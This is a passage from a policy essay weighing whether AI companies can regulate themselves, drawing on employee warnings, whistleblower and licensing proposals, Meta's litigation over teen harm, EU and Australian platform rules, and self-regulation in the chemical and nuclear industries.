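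The few public estimates fit this pattern. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, compares this with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. One estimate and an old survey prove little, but they give no sign that people stay at Anthropic because they think the risk is small. Hubinger has stayed, and says the company is "trying its best" but has no plan yet for making superhuman AI safe.

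Selection continues after people join. *New York Magazine* interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese account of those interviews, they had known about the dangers before joining, and some had joined because of them, but they later lost trust in the companies. If people leave when they lose that trust, those who remain will trust their employer more than most informed people would.

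El Observador lists twelve people who left with public warnings, ten of them from OpenAI. Two of those ten, Leike and Benjamin Mann, now work at Anthropic, so a resignation can move a cautious person to a competitor without reducing the number of people building AI.

### Experiments on conflicts of interest and codes of ethics

Psychologists have tested whether people with a conflict of interest knowingly slant their public statements or come to believe what suits them. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave participants the same information about a company for sale. Some played auditors for the buyer and others played auditors for the seller. The seller's auditors reported a higher value.

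The experimenters then asked the auditors for their private estimates and paid them for accuracy, which gave anyone who had been exaggerating for a client a reason to stop. The private estimates still favoured the client. The auditors apparently believed their own biased valuations, in which case telling them to be honest would not have helped.

Like those valuations, a developer's risk estimates rest on evidence ambiguous enough to support several answers. The participants had only a brief laboratory role to bias them, while an engineer may have years-long friendships at a company and millions of dollars invested in it. But engineers have training and sceptical colleagues, and some have built their reputations on finding faults in AI systems. We can infer that sincerity does not protect against bias, but we can't infer how large the bias is at OpenAI or Anthropic, or that every team has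 it.

One possible remedy is a professional code of ethics. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. In the study, 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers read 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work and said what they would do. Some participants received the code and were told to consider it, while a control group did not receive it. The code had no observable effect on their decisions.

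The study was a reasonable test of handing someone a document, which is how many companies introduce their principles. It did not test long training or a code backed by penalties. The participants also faced imaginary problems, with no deadline or angry manager. A code might do even worse under real pressure, though it might also help an engineer who already wanted to refuse an instruction and needed something to cite.

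### Employees who criticise their companies

Many engineers have warned the public about their own products, which suggests that pay and loyalty don't reliably make them complacent. In July 2026, the staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the United States government for help in slowing AI development if necessary. It eventually had more than 1,300 signatures, and Wang estimated that the signatories made up 8 to 10 percent of the leading developers' staff. They warned that automated AI research could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and they wanted the effort to be international.

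The letter asked for the means to slow AI development later, as Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* reports. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, less accurately treated it as a call to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it. Signing probably took little courage at those two companies, so the letter is weak evidence that staff would oppose their employers. It is better evidence that people at every level of these companies feel pressure to race, since the signatories say that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

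Coxon's resignation two months later was a much more direct criticism. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and called the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", as quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, publicly supported much of his account and kept their jobs. Marks wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems and that companies kept building them because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Hubinger said he thought the risk from present models was low but that he was worried about much more powerful ones.

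*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe the two companies' most powerful internal models can be safely released. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the companies. Some employees think the problems are fixable, while others want to stop training new models. Employees who knew what releasing these models could mean said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

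Two dozen sources cannot show what share of several thousand employees agree, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, but several of the employees who spoke to Mills thought executives were out of touch with the danger. Both could be right if Marks meant senior researchers. OpenAI replied that it had new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

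Some of these critics have influence. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for the most sought-after researchers has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Executives have a reason to listen to researchers they can't replace. Greg Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group after researchers criticised the group. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to support a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. They may be claiming too much credit, since OpenAI says its policy positions follow from what it sees in its own technology, and Curi notes that the political backlash against AI had also influenced executives.

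### Whistleblower protection

American whistleblower law mainly protects people who report that their employer has broken the law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars companies listed on a stock exchange from punishing employees who report fraud against shareholders, so Anthropic's staff gained that protection when the company listed in November. The act would probably protect an employee who reported believing that Anthropic had lied to investors about its safety tests, but it would not protect one who thought only that the tests were too short, because a company that tests too little has not necessarily deceived anyone.

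California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, goes further. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so an engineer worried that a chatbot was harming individual children would have to rely on other laws.

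California's protection for employees who report dangers covers only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so Coxon, who trained models, might not have qualified. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not conversations with an evaluator such as METR. If Korbak could show that his internal warnings met the legal standard and contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. His claim would be much weaker if OpenAI dismissed him for what he told METR.

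A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect people who report serious AI dangers. In the European Union, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

Better whistleblower protection would make it less risky to speak, and it would help most where a company is hiding a fact that officials could use. It would do less for the staff who talked to Mills, because their companies already admit publicly that the hardest safety problems are unsolved. Even an excellent report would not give officials the power to stop a release.

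### Licensing engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma (2025) proposes giving engineers more power by making AI engineering a licensed profession, like medicine. Anyone building commercial AI products would need standard training and proof of competence. The profession would write binding technical and ethical standards, and its tribunals would hear complaints from colleagues and the public. An engineer who fell below the standard could lose the right to practise.

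Sharma gives the example of AI tools for diagnosing and predicting COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds in 2020, some in only four weeks. Reviewers found basic errors and concluded that none was ready for patients, but hospitals were already using some. In a licensed profession, the engineers responsible for such errors would have faced malpractice charges.

Licensing could also make it easier to refuse an order. At present, an engineer who refuses to cut a safety test may lose the work to a colleague who will cut it. If both could lose their licences for cutting the test, the manager would have nobody else to ask. A common rule can relieve race pressure between companies in the same way. A licensing body could punish people who ignored its standards, so the failure of the computing code in McNamara's experiment does not count against Sharma's proposal.

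A licensed engineer would still work for the developer, which would decide who was promoted, pay in shares and own the data needed to judge a model. The risk of losing a licence would give the engineer a reason to refuse a bad order, but the rewards for obeying would remain. Accountants have licences, standards and tribunals, yet auditors may still be biased towards their clients, which was the subject of the experiment by Moore and colleagues. Boeing's safety representatives were in a similar position, because Boeing paid them while they certified aircraft on behalf of the regulator.

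It is also unclear what the standards would contain. The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that AI engineers are ready for a professional standard of care, because the field is young and has no consensus on good practice. Sharma replies that this is a reason to create a profession that would develop one. That seems right for familiar errors, such as testing a medical tool on its training data, where a tribunal could punish an engineer for ignoring a known method. It is less convincing for the most advanced models. Marks says that nobody has a reliable way to align them, so a tribunal could hardly punish an engineer for failing to use one.

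Even if engineers held themselves to very high professional standards, that would address only part of the argument for regulating AI by law, because it would not settle who should decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Bad judgement or too little power

If engineers' judgement of the danger is biased, giving them a veto would achieve little, and outsiders should check their estimates. If their judgement is sound but managers can ignore it, engineers need authority and protection instead.

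The public evidence favours the second explanation for the safety researchers who have spoken out. The kind of bias Moore and colleagues found should have made them less worried than outsiders, but Hubinger, Marks and Coxon have all described the danger in terms unlikely to help their employer's sales. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed also recognised problems but lacked the authority to fix them. However, we hear mostly from those who are alarmed. The engineers most affected by bias would probably see nothing to report. One director interviewed by Ali and colleagues, for example, had never consulted his company's fairness team and said that ethical issues "rarely surface", although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

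Bias is a more serious worry when engineers decide whether to continue. The belief that careful people must build dangerous AI before careless people do may be correct, but an engineer whose shares are worth $10 million has a strong financial motive to hold it. People who reject this belief tend not to join AI companies or not to stay, so an engineer's colleagues are unlikely to challenge it. Outsiders should therefore take insiders' warnings about danger more seriously than their assurances that competing to build AI first is worthwhile.

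Giving engineers more power would not remove the pressure to race either. An engineer with a veto at Anthropic could stop Anthropic's model but not OpenAI's, and would face the same argument for going ahead as Amodei.

The influence engineers have may not last, because it depends on their being hard to replace. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A company that needed fewer researchers would have less to fear from a resignation or a strike.

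## The comparison with social media

Critics who doubt that promises, boards or engineers can restrain AI developers often point to social media, an industry that has already tried to regulate itself. In the week of the White House accord, Khan wrote that Meta began overseeing its own behaviour in about 2018, and that almost a decade later jury trials revealed it had been concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. She thinks leaving regulation to the AI companies would be a clear mistake.

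Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Social media companies found evidence that their products harmed some users, and kept it to themselves.
2. The features involved were profitable, so the companies did too little about them.
3. Self-regulation did not correct this, and it helped to delay laws that might have.
4. AI developers are in much the same position.

Therefore self-regulation will probably fail for AI too.

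Meta and Google run social media platforms and also train AI models, so their conduct in social media is direct evidence of how they might behave in AI. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the argument depends on how similar the two industries are. Khan is fairly cautious about that and writes only that "some parallels are emerging". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, goes further and considers it "quite clear" from the evidence that self-regulation does not work.

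### Meta's research on teenagers

Much of what outsiders know about Meta's research on teenagers comes from leaked documents. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) described three years of internal studies at the company, then called Facebook, which used focus groups, diary studies and surveys. In one presentation, the company's researchers reported that 32 percent of teenage girls said Instagram added to their distress at times when they were already unhappy with their bodies. The researchers thought comparing oneself with others was a bigger problem on Instagram than on TikTok or Snapchat, because Instagram concentrates on bodies and lifestyle. They also warned that the Explore page, which an algorithm fills, could lead users deep into harmful material.

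These features were central to the product, and the company saw Instagram as its best hope of growth among teenagers. The documents therefore fit the second step of the argument, though they do not prove that the company kept the features for profit.

In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, the company's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), replied that the newspaper had misread the studies. The "one in three" on a 2019 slide referred only to girls who already had problems with body image. Of those girls, 22 percent said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5 percent said it made no difference. On the other eleven problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Some findings came from only 40 teenagers, and none of the studies measured cause and effect. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research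 Deck 1* adds that fewer than 150 girls in six countries answered the questions about body image.

These are good objections to the word "toxic", but they do not explain why the company withheld the studies from people who asked for them. In August 2021 two senators requested its research on young people's mental health, and it replied with a six-page letter that included none of its studies. Raychoudhury denied that the company had hidden anything, but the company published the two main sets of slides only after the newspaper had described them. If the samples were too small to settle the question, the company had more reason to let outside scientists run larger studies with its data.

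The company looked for remedies, and tested hiding the number of "likes" on posts, but found that this didn't improve overall well-being. Wells and colleagues report that it offered the change anyway, after executives argued that the press and parents would see it as a sign that Instagram cared. A former Instagram researcher told Wells and colleagues that the research team was "standing directly between people and their bonuses", much like the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed.

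A 2020 study by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen, called Project Mercury, came closer to measuring cause and effect. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to a court filing by American school districts, described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta then called off further work and published nothing. One employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes. The filing also alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

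Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that Mercury was a pilot that tried and failed to overcome expectation effects, according to LegalReader. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and if they expect to feel better, they may say that they do, whatever the app was doing to them. This is a real weakness in the study, and the plaintiffs' lawyers chose which documents to quote. But a company that badly wanted to know how Facebook affected people could have tried a better design.

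Meta continued to study teenagers, and in the 2023–24 school year its researchers surveyed 1,149 of them, including 223 who often felt worse about their bodies after using Instagram. Material close to eating-disorder content made up 10.5 percent of what those 223 saw, compared with 3.3 percent for the others, the Oman Observer reports. The posts may have caused the dissatisfaction, or unhappy teenagers may have lingered on such posts and led the algorithm to show them more. The public learned of this study, too, from an internal document that Reuters had reviewed.

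The record supports a modest version of the first step. Meta had evidence of possible harm, though not proof that Instagram was making a generation of teenagers ill, and it told the public and Congress less than it knew.

### The trials of 2026

Two juries found against Meta on consecutive days in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors found that Meta had knowingly damaged the mental health of children and had hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its services. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child.

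| Case | Outcome | Amount | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaley, Los Angeles | Jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in her harm | $6 million, shared with YouTube | Appealed in July |
| New Mexico, child safety | Jury found violations of consumer law; judge then ordered changes to the platforms | $942 million | Said it would appeal |
| 47 states, child safety | Settlement in the second week of trial, subject to a judge's approval | Up to $17 billion over ten years | Accepted no liability |
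| New Mexico, privacy and content moderation | Jury found 43 million violations of consumer law | $25 billion | Said it would appeal |

Khan's summary of the trials goes a little beyond the verdicts. WTOP News' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that the concealment in the New Mexico verdict concerned sexual exploitation, not the research on mental health. The Los Angeles jury did hold the companies responsible for failing to warn about their platforms' risks, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). But no other jury has yet decided whether social media addiction harmed a particular person. Companies settled the next cases or the plaintiffs dropped them. CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* reports that a second Los Angeles trial ended in November when Snap, the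 last defendant, settled. Thousands of lawsuits remain.

The New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, compared Meta to a factory whose products are advertising and content and whose pollution is harm to children, according to TRT Haber's *Meta'ya çocuk güvenliği davasında rekor ceza*, a Turkish report. He was in effect describing an externality, since he said the burden falls on families, schools, hospitals and the police.

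The courts have probably not made that pollution expensive enough. The $17 billion averages at most $1.7 billion a year, less than 3 percent of Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion. In the privacy case, New Mexico's lawyers asked for at least $35 billion, arguing that Meta would change only if the sum affected its share price. After the judge awarded $25 billion, the shares traded 2 percent higher, according to Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. Investors may have expected Meta to win its appeal, since the company argues that the jury never found that any New Mexican had seen the misleading statements or suffered from them. The settlement with the states did hurt Meta in the short run, adding about $10 billion to its third-quarter legal expenses. Operating income fell 37 percent from a year earlier, as Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion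 penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026) reports.

The settlement's conditions may matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. Meta must also hide "like" counts from minors and offer them a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm. Its earlier voluntary measures restricted users much less. Instagram had publicly promoted its "Take a Break" feature, but only 1.8 percent of teenagers used it, according to an internal document shown at the trial and reported in The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*.

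An independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general, but under the White House accord an AI developer's auditor reports to the company's board. The settlement also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, so the states could enforce that ban without proving a new breach of consumer law.

Competitive pressure affected even this agreement. The daily limit will drop from two hours to one if other platforms accept similar terms. Meta will owe about $5.3 billion of the total only if YouTube and TikTok adopt comparable protections and pay matching sums, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*. Meta's reason is plausible, because a teenager who runs out of time on Instagram can open TikTok. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it made some of its safety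 measures depend on what competitors do. The difference is that Meta will have to keep the two-hour limit whatever its rivals decide.

### What the Oversight Board could decide

Meta's most ambitious attempt at self-regulation was the Oversight Board, a kind of private court that reviews decisions about what people may post. Mark Zuckerberg proposed it in November 2018. The company put $130 million into a trust to fund it, chose the first four co-chairs, and then selected the other members with them. The board took its first cases in late 2020. Its charter forbids the trustees from removing members because of their rulings, which gave members more security than OpenAI's directors had in 2023.

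The company promised to obey the board's rulings on whether a particular post or account should stay up, unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to general policy. The company must respond to these recommendations but need not accept them.

The case of Donald Trump's accounts showed the limits of the board's power. Facebook suspended them indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The board upheld the suspension that May, but it ruled that an indefinite penalty had no basis in the company's rules and told Facebook to choose a proper one. Facebook later set a term of two years. The board had also asked whether the design of Facebook's news feed had made Trump's posts more visible, but Facebook declined to answer.

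The board therefore had real authority over individual posts but not over how the product worked. It could not order Meta to change its recommendation algorithm, limit the time teenagers spent on Instagram or publish its research, so it had no way to prevent most of the harm alleged in the 2026 trials. These limits came from the remit Meta gave the board, which excluded the profitable features, and are not evidence that the board did its job badly.

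On paper, AI developers have done better in this respect. OpenAI's safety committee can stop the release of a model, a decision central to the company's business. But neither body can do much about a question that its founding documents leave out, and a committee with power over releases might have none over a dangerous model that a developer uses only internally.

### Voluntary codes and binding law in Europe

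Europe offers a more direct comparison because the same platforms have operated there under both voluntary codes and law. In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission, the EU's executive, to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. The Commission checked compliance by having civil-society groups submit reports and record how the platforms responded.

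| Year of test | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported content removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The rise to 2020 is good evidence that a voluntary code can change companies' behavior when outsiders measure the results and publish them. It is weaker evidence for self-regulation without a threat of law, since Germany passed a statute in 2017 with fines of up to €50 million for platforms that failed to deal with illegal content. When performance fell after 2020, the Commission could not impose a penalty under the code. Removal rates are also an imperfect measure of success, because a platform can raise them by deleting lawful posts.

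A separate code on disinformation began in 2018. Companies promised, among other things, to stop those who spread disinformation from earning advertising money and to give researchers more data. Twitter withdrew in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought it, and faced no legal penalty for leaving. Companies can also leave the White House accord, which Musk has since signed, without legal penalty.

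The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply to the largest ones three months after Twitter withdrew. They must assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, undergo independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. These duties apply even to companies that refuse to sign a code, and the Commission can fine violators up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

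The Commission has enforced the Act quickly in one case and slowly in another. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos, which they could exchange for vouchers. The Commission feared that the rewards would be addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended them within days, and by August it had made a legally binding promise not to bring them back in the EU. The Commission opened its case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and took two years to impose a €120 million fine, the first under the Act, for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. The part of the case about illegal content and disinformation was still open when the fine was imposed.

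Stopping one new feature was much easier than judging how a whole platform handled disinformation. The TikTok case is encouraging for those who want regulators to assess AI products before millions of people depend on them, but officials only had to decide whether to allow a simple reward scheme. Most questions about an advanced AI model would be harder.

### Australia's minimum age

Australia chose a blunter rule. Since 10 December 2025 it has required ten large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. By mid-January the platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the country's eSafety Commissioner.

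That is a large effect in five weeks, but one child can have several accounts, so we cannot infer from it how many children stopped using social media, let alone whether they became happier or safer. Some teenagers tried smaller apps that the rule did not cover. Children can also watch YouTube without an account, and the company complained that they would then lose its parental controls. When Britain's Online Safety Act began requiring age checks for pornography and other harmful material in July 2025, it led to a sharp rise in the use of virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country.

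Binding rules can change companies' conduct faster than promises do, but the number of closed accounts does not show whether the change helps the people the rules are meant to protect.

### Where the industries differ

AI developers publish warnings about their own products that social media companies never matched. Anthropic's prospectus and risk reports contain several, whereas Meta's studies mostly reached the public through leaks and lawsuits. The difference is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic's public report left out examples that reflected badly on its monitoring.

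The two industries differ less in asking for regulation. Zuckerberg called for new rules on harmful content and privacy in 2019, while his company's researchers were studying Instagram's effects on teenagers. West complained that OpenAI worded its requests to exclude the products it was already selling. The National offers a more generous explanation, that AI companies want common rules so that none is put at a disadvantage by restraining itself alone. Meta may have asked YouTube and TikTok to adopt its new limits for the same reason.

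Openness may also be hard to sustain. Lawyers used Meta's own research against it, and they would have had less evidence if the company had never studied teenagers. An AI developer's lawyers could conclude that the company should investigate less or write less down. Laws that require companies to test for harm, rather than only holding them responsible for harm they knew about, would weaken that temptation.

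The speed of the harm is another difference. Instagram's researchers reported problems in 2019, newspapers described them in 2021, and juries gave their verdicts in 2026. A slow legal response can still help when harm builds up over years, because there are always more teenagers to protect. It would do little about an AI-assisted attack that shut down hospitals overnight. If AI harms are sudden, the case for acting in advance is stronger than it was for social media, but lawmakers would have to act with less knowledge. The states could ask Meta to hide "like" counts because people had used them for years, and nobody has comparable experience of a catastrophe caused by AI.

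Other AI harms would develop slowly and closely resemble those of social media. A chatbot that keeps lonely teenagers talking for hours makes money from their attention, as an endless feed does, and the New Mexico judge's order against Meta limits how its chatbots can interact with children. The comparison is therefore much better evidence about companion apps than about models that might help someone build a biological weapon.

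The law has also treated the two industries differently. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. For decades it blocked many lawsuits against platforms over their users' posts. Kaley's lawyers avoided this protection by challenging design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, as the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains.

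Whether Section 230 covers AI output is disputed. A chatbot composes its own sentences, which suggests that its developer helped to create the information and so has no protection. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar remark at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. The opposing argument is that a model draws on other people's writing and responds to a user's request. That argument seems strongest when a chatbot quotes a web page and weakest when it gives a troubled teenager advice of its own.

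Khan notes that several judges have already allowed lawsuits against AI companies to go beyond the first stage. If courts continue to do so, AI developers will face claims for damages much earlier in the industry's life than Facebook did. Social media companies' protection from such lawsuits may partly explain why self-regulation failed there, in which case the same failure is less likely in AI. However, early lawsuits would not solve the judgement-proof problem.

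### The dispute over how much harm social media does

Scientists disagree about whether social media has badly harmed young people, which complicates the comparison. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt argue that it has. Andrew Przybylski of the Oxford Internet Institute led studies that found little correlation between social media use and depression. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research did not show that social media caused changes in adolescents' health across the population.

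Experiments have found only small effects. Before the 2020 American election, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, working with researchers at Meta, paid adults to stop using Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Those who left Facebook reported that their mood improved by about 0.06 standard deviations more than that of people who left for only a week. A change of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. As in Project Mercury, the participants knew they had stopped.

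Meta points out that the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode fell from 21 percent in 2021 to 15 percent in 2024, while social media use held steady or rose. The decline counts against the idea that more social media always means more depression, but it is weak evidence that the apps are harmless, because 2021 was a pandemic year and many other things changed afterwards.

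A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a minority. Wells and colleagues reported that about 22 million American teenagers used Instagram each day in 2021. If the app had seriously harmed 1 percent of them, that would have been 220,000 people, but the average for all teenagers would hardly have changed.

The dispute weakens any argument that self-regulation led to disaster in social media and will therefore do so in AI. It also gives some support to opponents of early regulation, since strict age limits would be hard to justify if the harm turned out to be slight. But it does not weaken the complaint that companies controlled the evidence. Przybylski, whose results Facebook's executives liked to cite, made that complaint himself. He told Wells and colleagues that "we can't study the active ingredient" because the data were inside the companies.

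Outside scientists can study AI more easily than social media in one respect, because they can question a released chatbot thousands of times and record its answers. They cannot do this with a model that a developer keeps to itself, and they cannot see what users tell a chatbot or what happens to those users afterwards. The settlement with the states should improve outside scientists' access to social media data, as Meta says it will establish an independent research foundation and share data with it from users who consent.

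## Self-regulation in other industries

The effects of self-regulation are easier to measure in some older industries than in social media, where scientists still disagree about how much harm is done. American factories must report how much of each toxic chemical they release, and injured workers' compensation claims leave a record. Researchers have used such records to test whether companies that join a self-regulation scheme do better than those that stay out, and how much outside inspection improves the results.

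### Chemical plants

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association introduced Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt.

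*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that the codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress every year. A company could have met the waste-reduction requirement by using less paper in its offices. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any.

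King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using emissions reports from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and recorded how far each plant was above or below that figure.

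Members did not improve faster than non-members. In some calculations they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction even though companies outside the scheme had done at least as well.

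Companies that joined also tended to pollute more than others of their size and type. King and Lenox suggest that a scheme without penalties attracts companies that want to benefit from its reputation, then gives them less reason to improve because outsiders find it harder to tell members apart. However, members may have appeared to pollute more partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

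The scheme may have done more to prevent accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants using one method, and 0.7 using another. The higher estimate relies on the assumption that pressure from pollution regulators led companies to join but did not itself make accidents less likely. This is doubtful, since a company under such pressure might also have repaired its plants. A similar analysis found that members' plants released about 16 percent more toxic pollution than comparable plants.

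A scheme can reduce accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly affect the neighbours and attract little attention. Companies already had good reasons to prevent explosions, so advice from other members could help them, but they had much less reason to act on advice about emissions.

Responsible Care may also have reduced the pressure that led companies to create it. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other chemical companies after a major industry crisis, and less after the scheme began. Members therefore gained some protection from one another's failures, whether or not they polluted less.

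The industry replied to King and Lenox that it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside checks, according to the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 the association also required members to obtain certification from an outside auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna studied 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2019). Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, 2018).

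These results do not rule out a small benefit, but they suggest that an outside auditor does not always fix a weak scheme. A probable reason is that the auditors certify a company's management system, and a company can have all the required procedures and still emit as much as before.

The American Chemistry Council still reports its members' progress without comparing them with other companies. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports a 45 percent fall in sulphur oxide emissions since 2017 and a 2 percent rise in hazardous air pollutants. The council attributes the rise to more plants reporting. Without a comparison, we can't tell from either figure what Responsible Care achieved.

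### Nuclear power

The best-known success of self-regulation followed the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. That December, the companies running American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

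INPO sends experienced operators to look for problems at nuclear plants and grades the plants on what they find. *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reported that INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years. It keeps its reports from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a bad grade embarrasses them in front of people whose opinion they value. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees calls the change in nuclear safety extraordinary and credits much of it to this pressure.

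Unplanned reactor shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, became much rarer during the 1980s. But every American operator belonged to INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The government also tightened its rules and enforcement after the accident, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out. INPO probably helped, but we cannot tell how much of the improvement it caused.

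INPO also relied on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut a reactor down. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO's inspectors had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators there were sleeping on duty and closed the plant, and INPO then condemned the owner's management. The company replaced its top executives only after both of these steps.

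Insurance gave companies another reason to cooperate. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator must help pay for a major accident at any other operator's reactor. Reddy, a commentator on AI policy, argues that companies therefore had a strong reason to watch one another. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO, writes that a plant would find it almost impossible to get insurance without belonging to INPO. In 1979, however, an operator owed at most $5 million for each of its own reactors when another operator had an accident, far less than it would lose if the government closed its plants. Insurance probably did more to keep companies in INPO than to make them create it.

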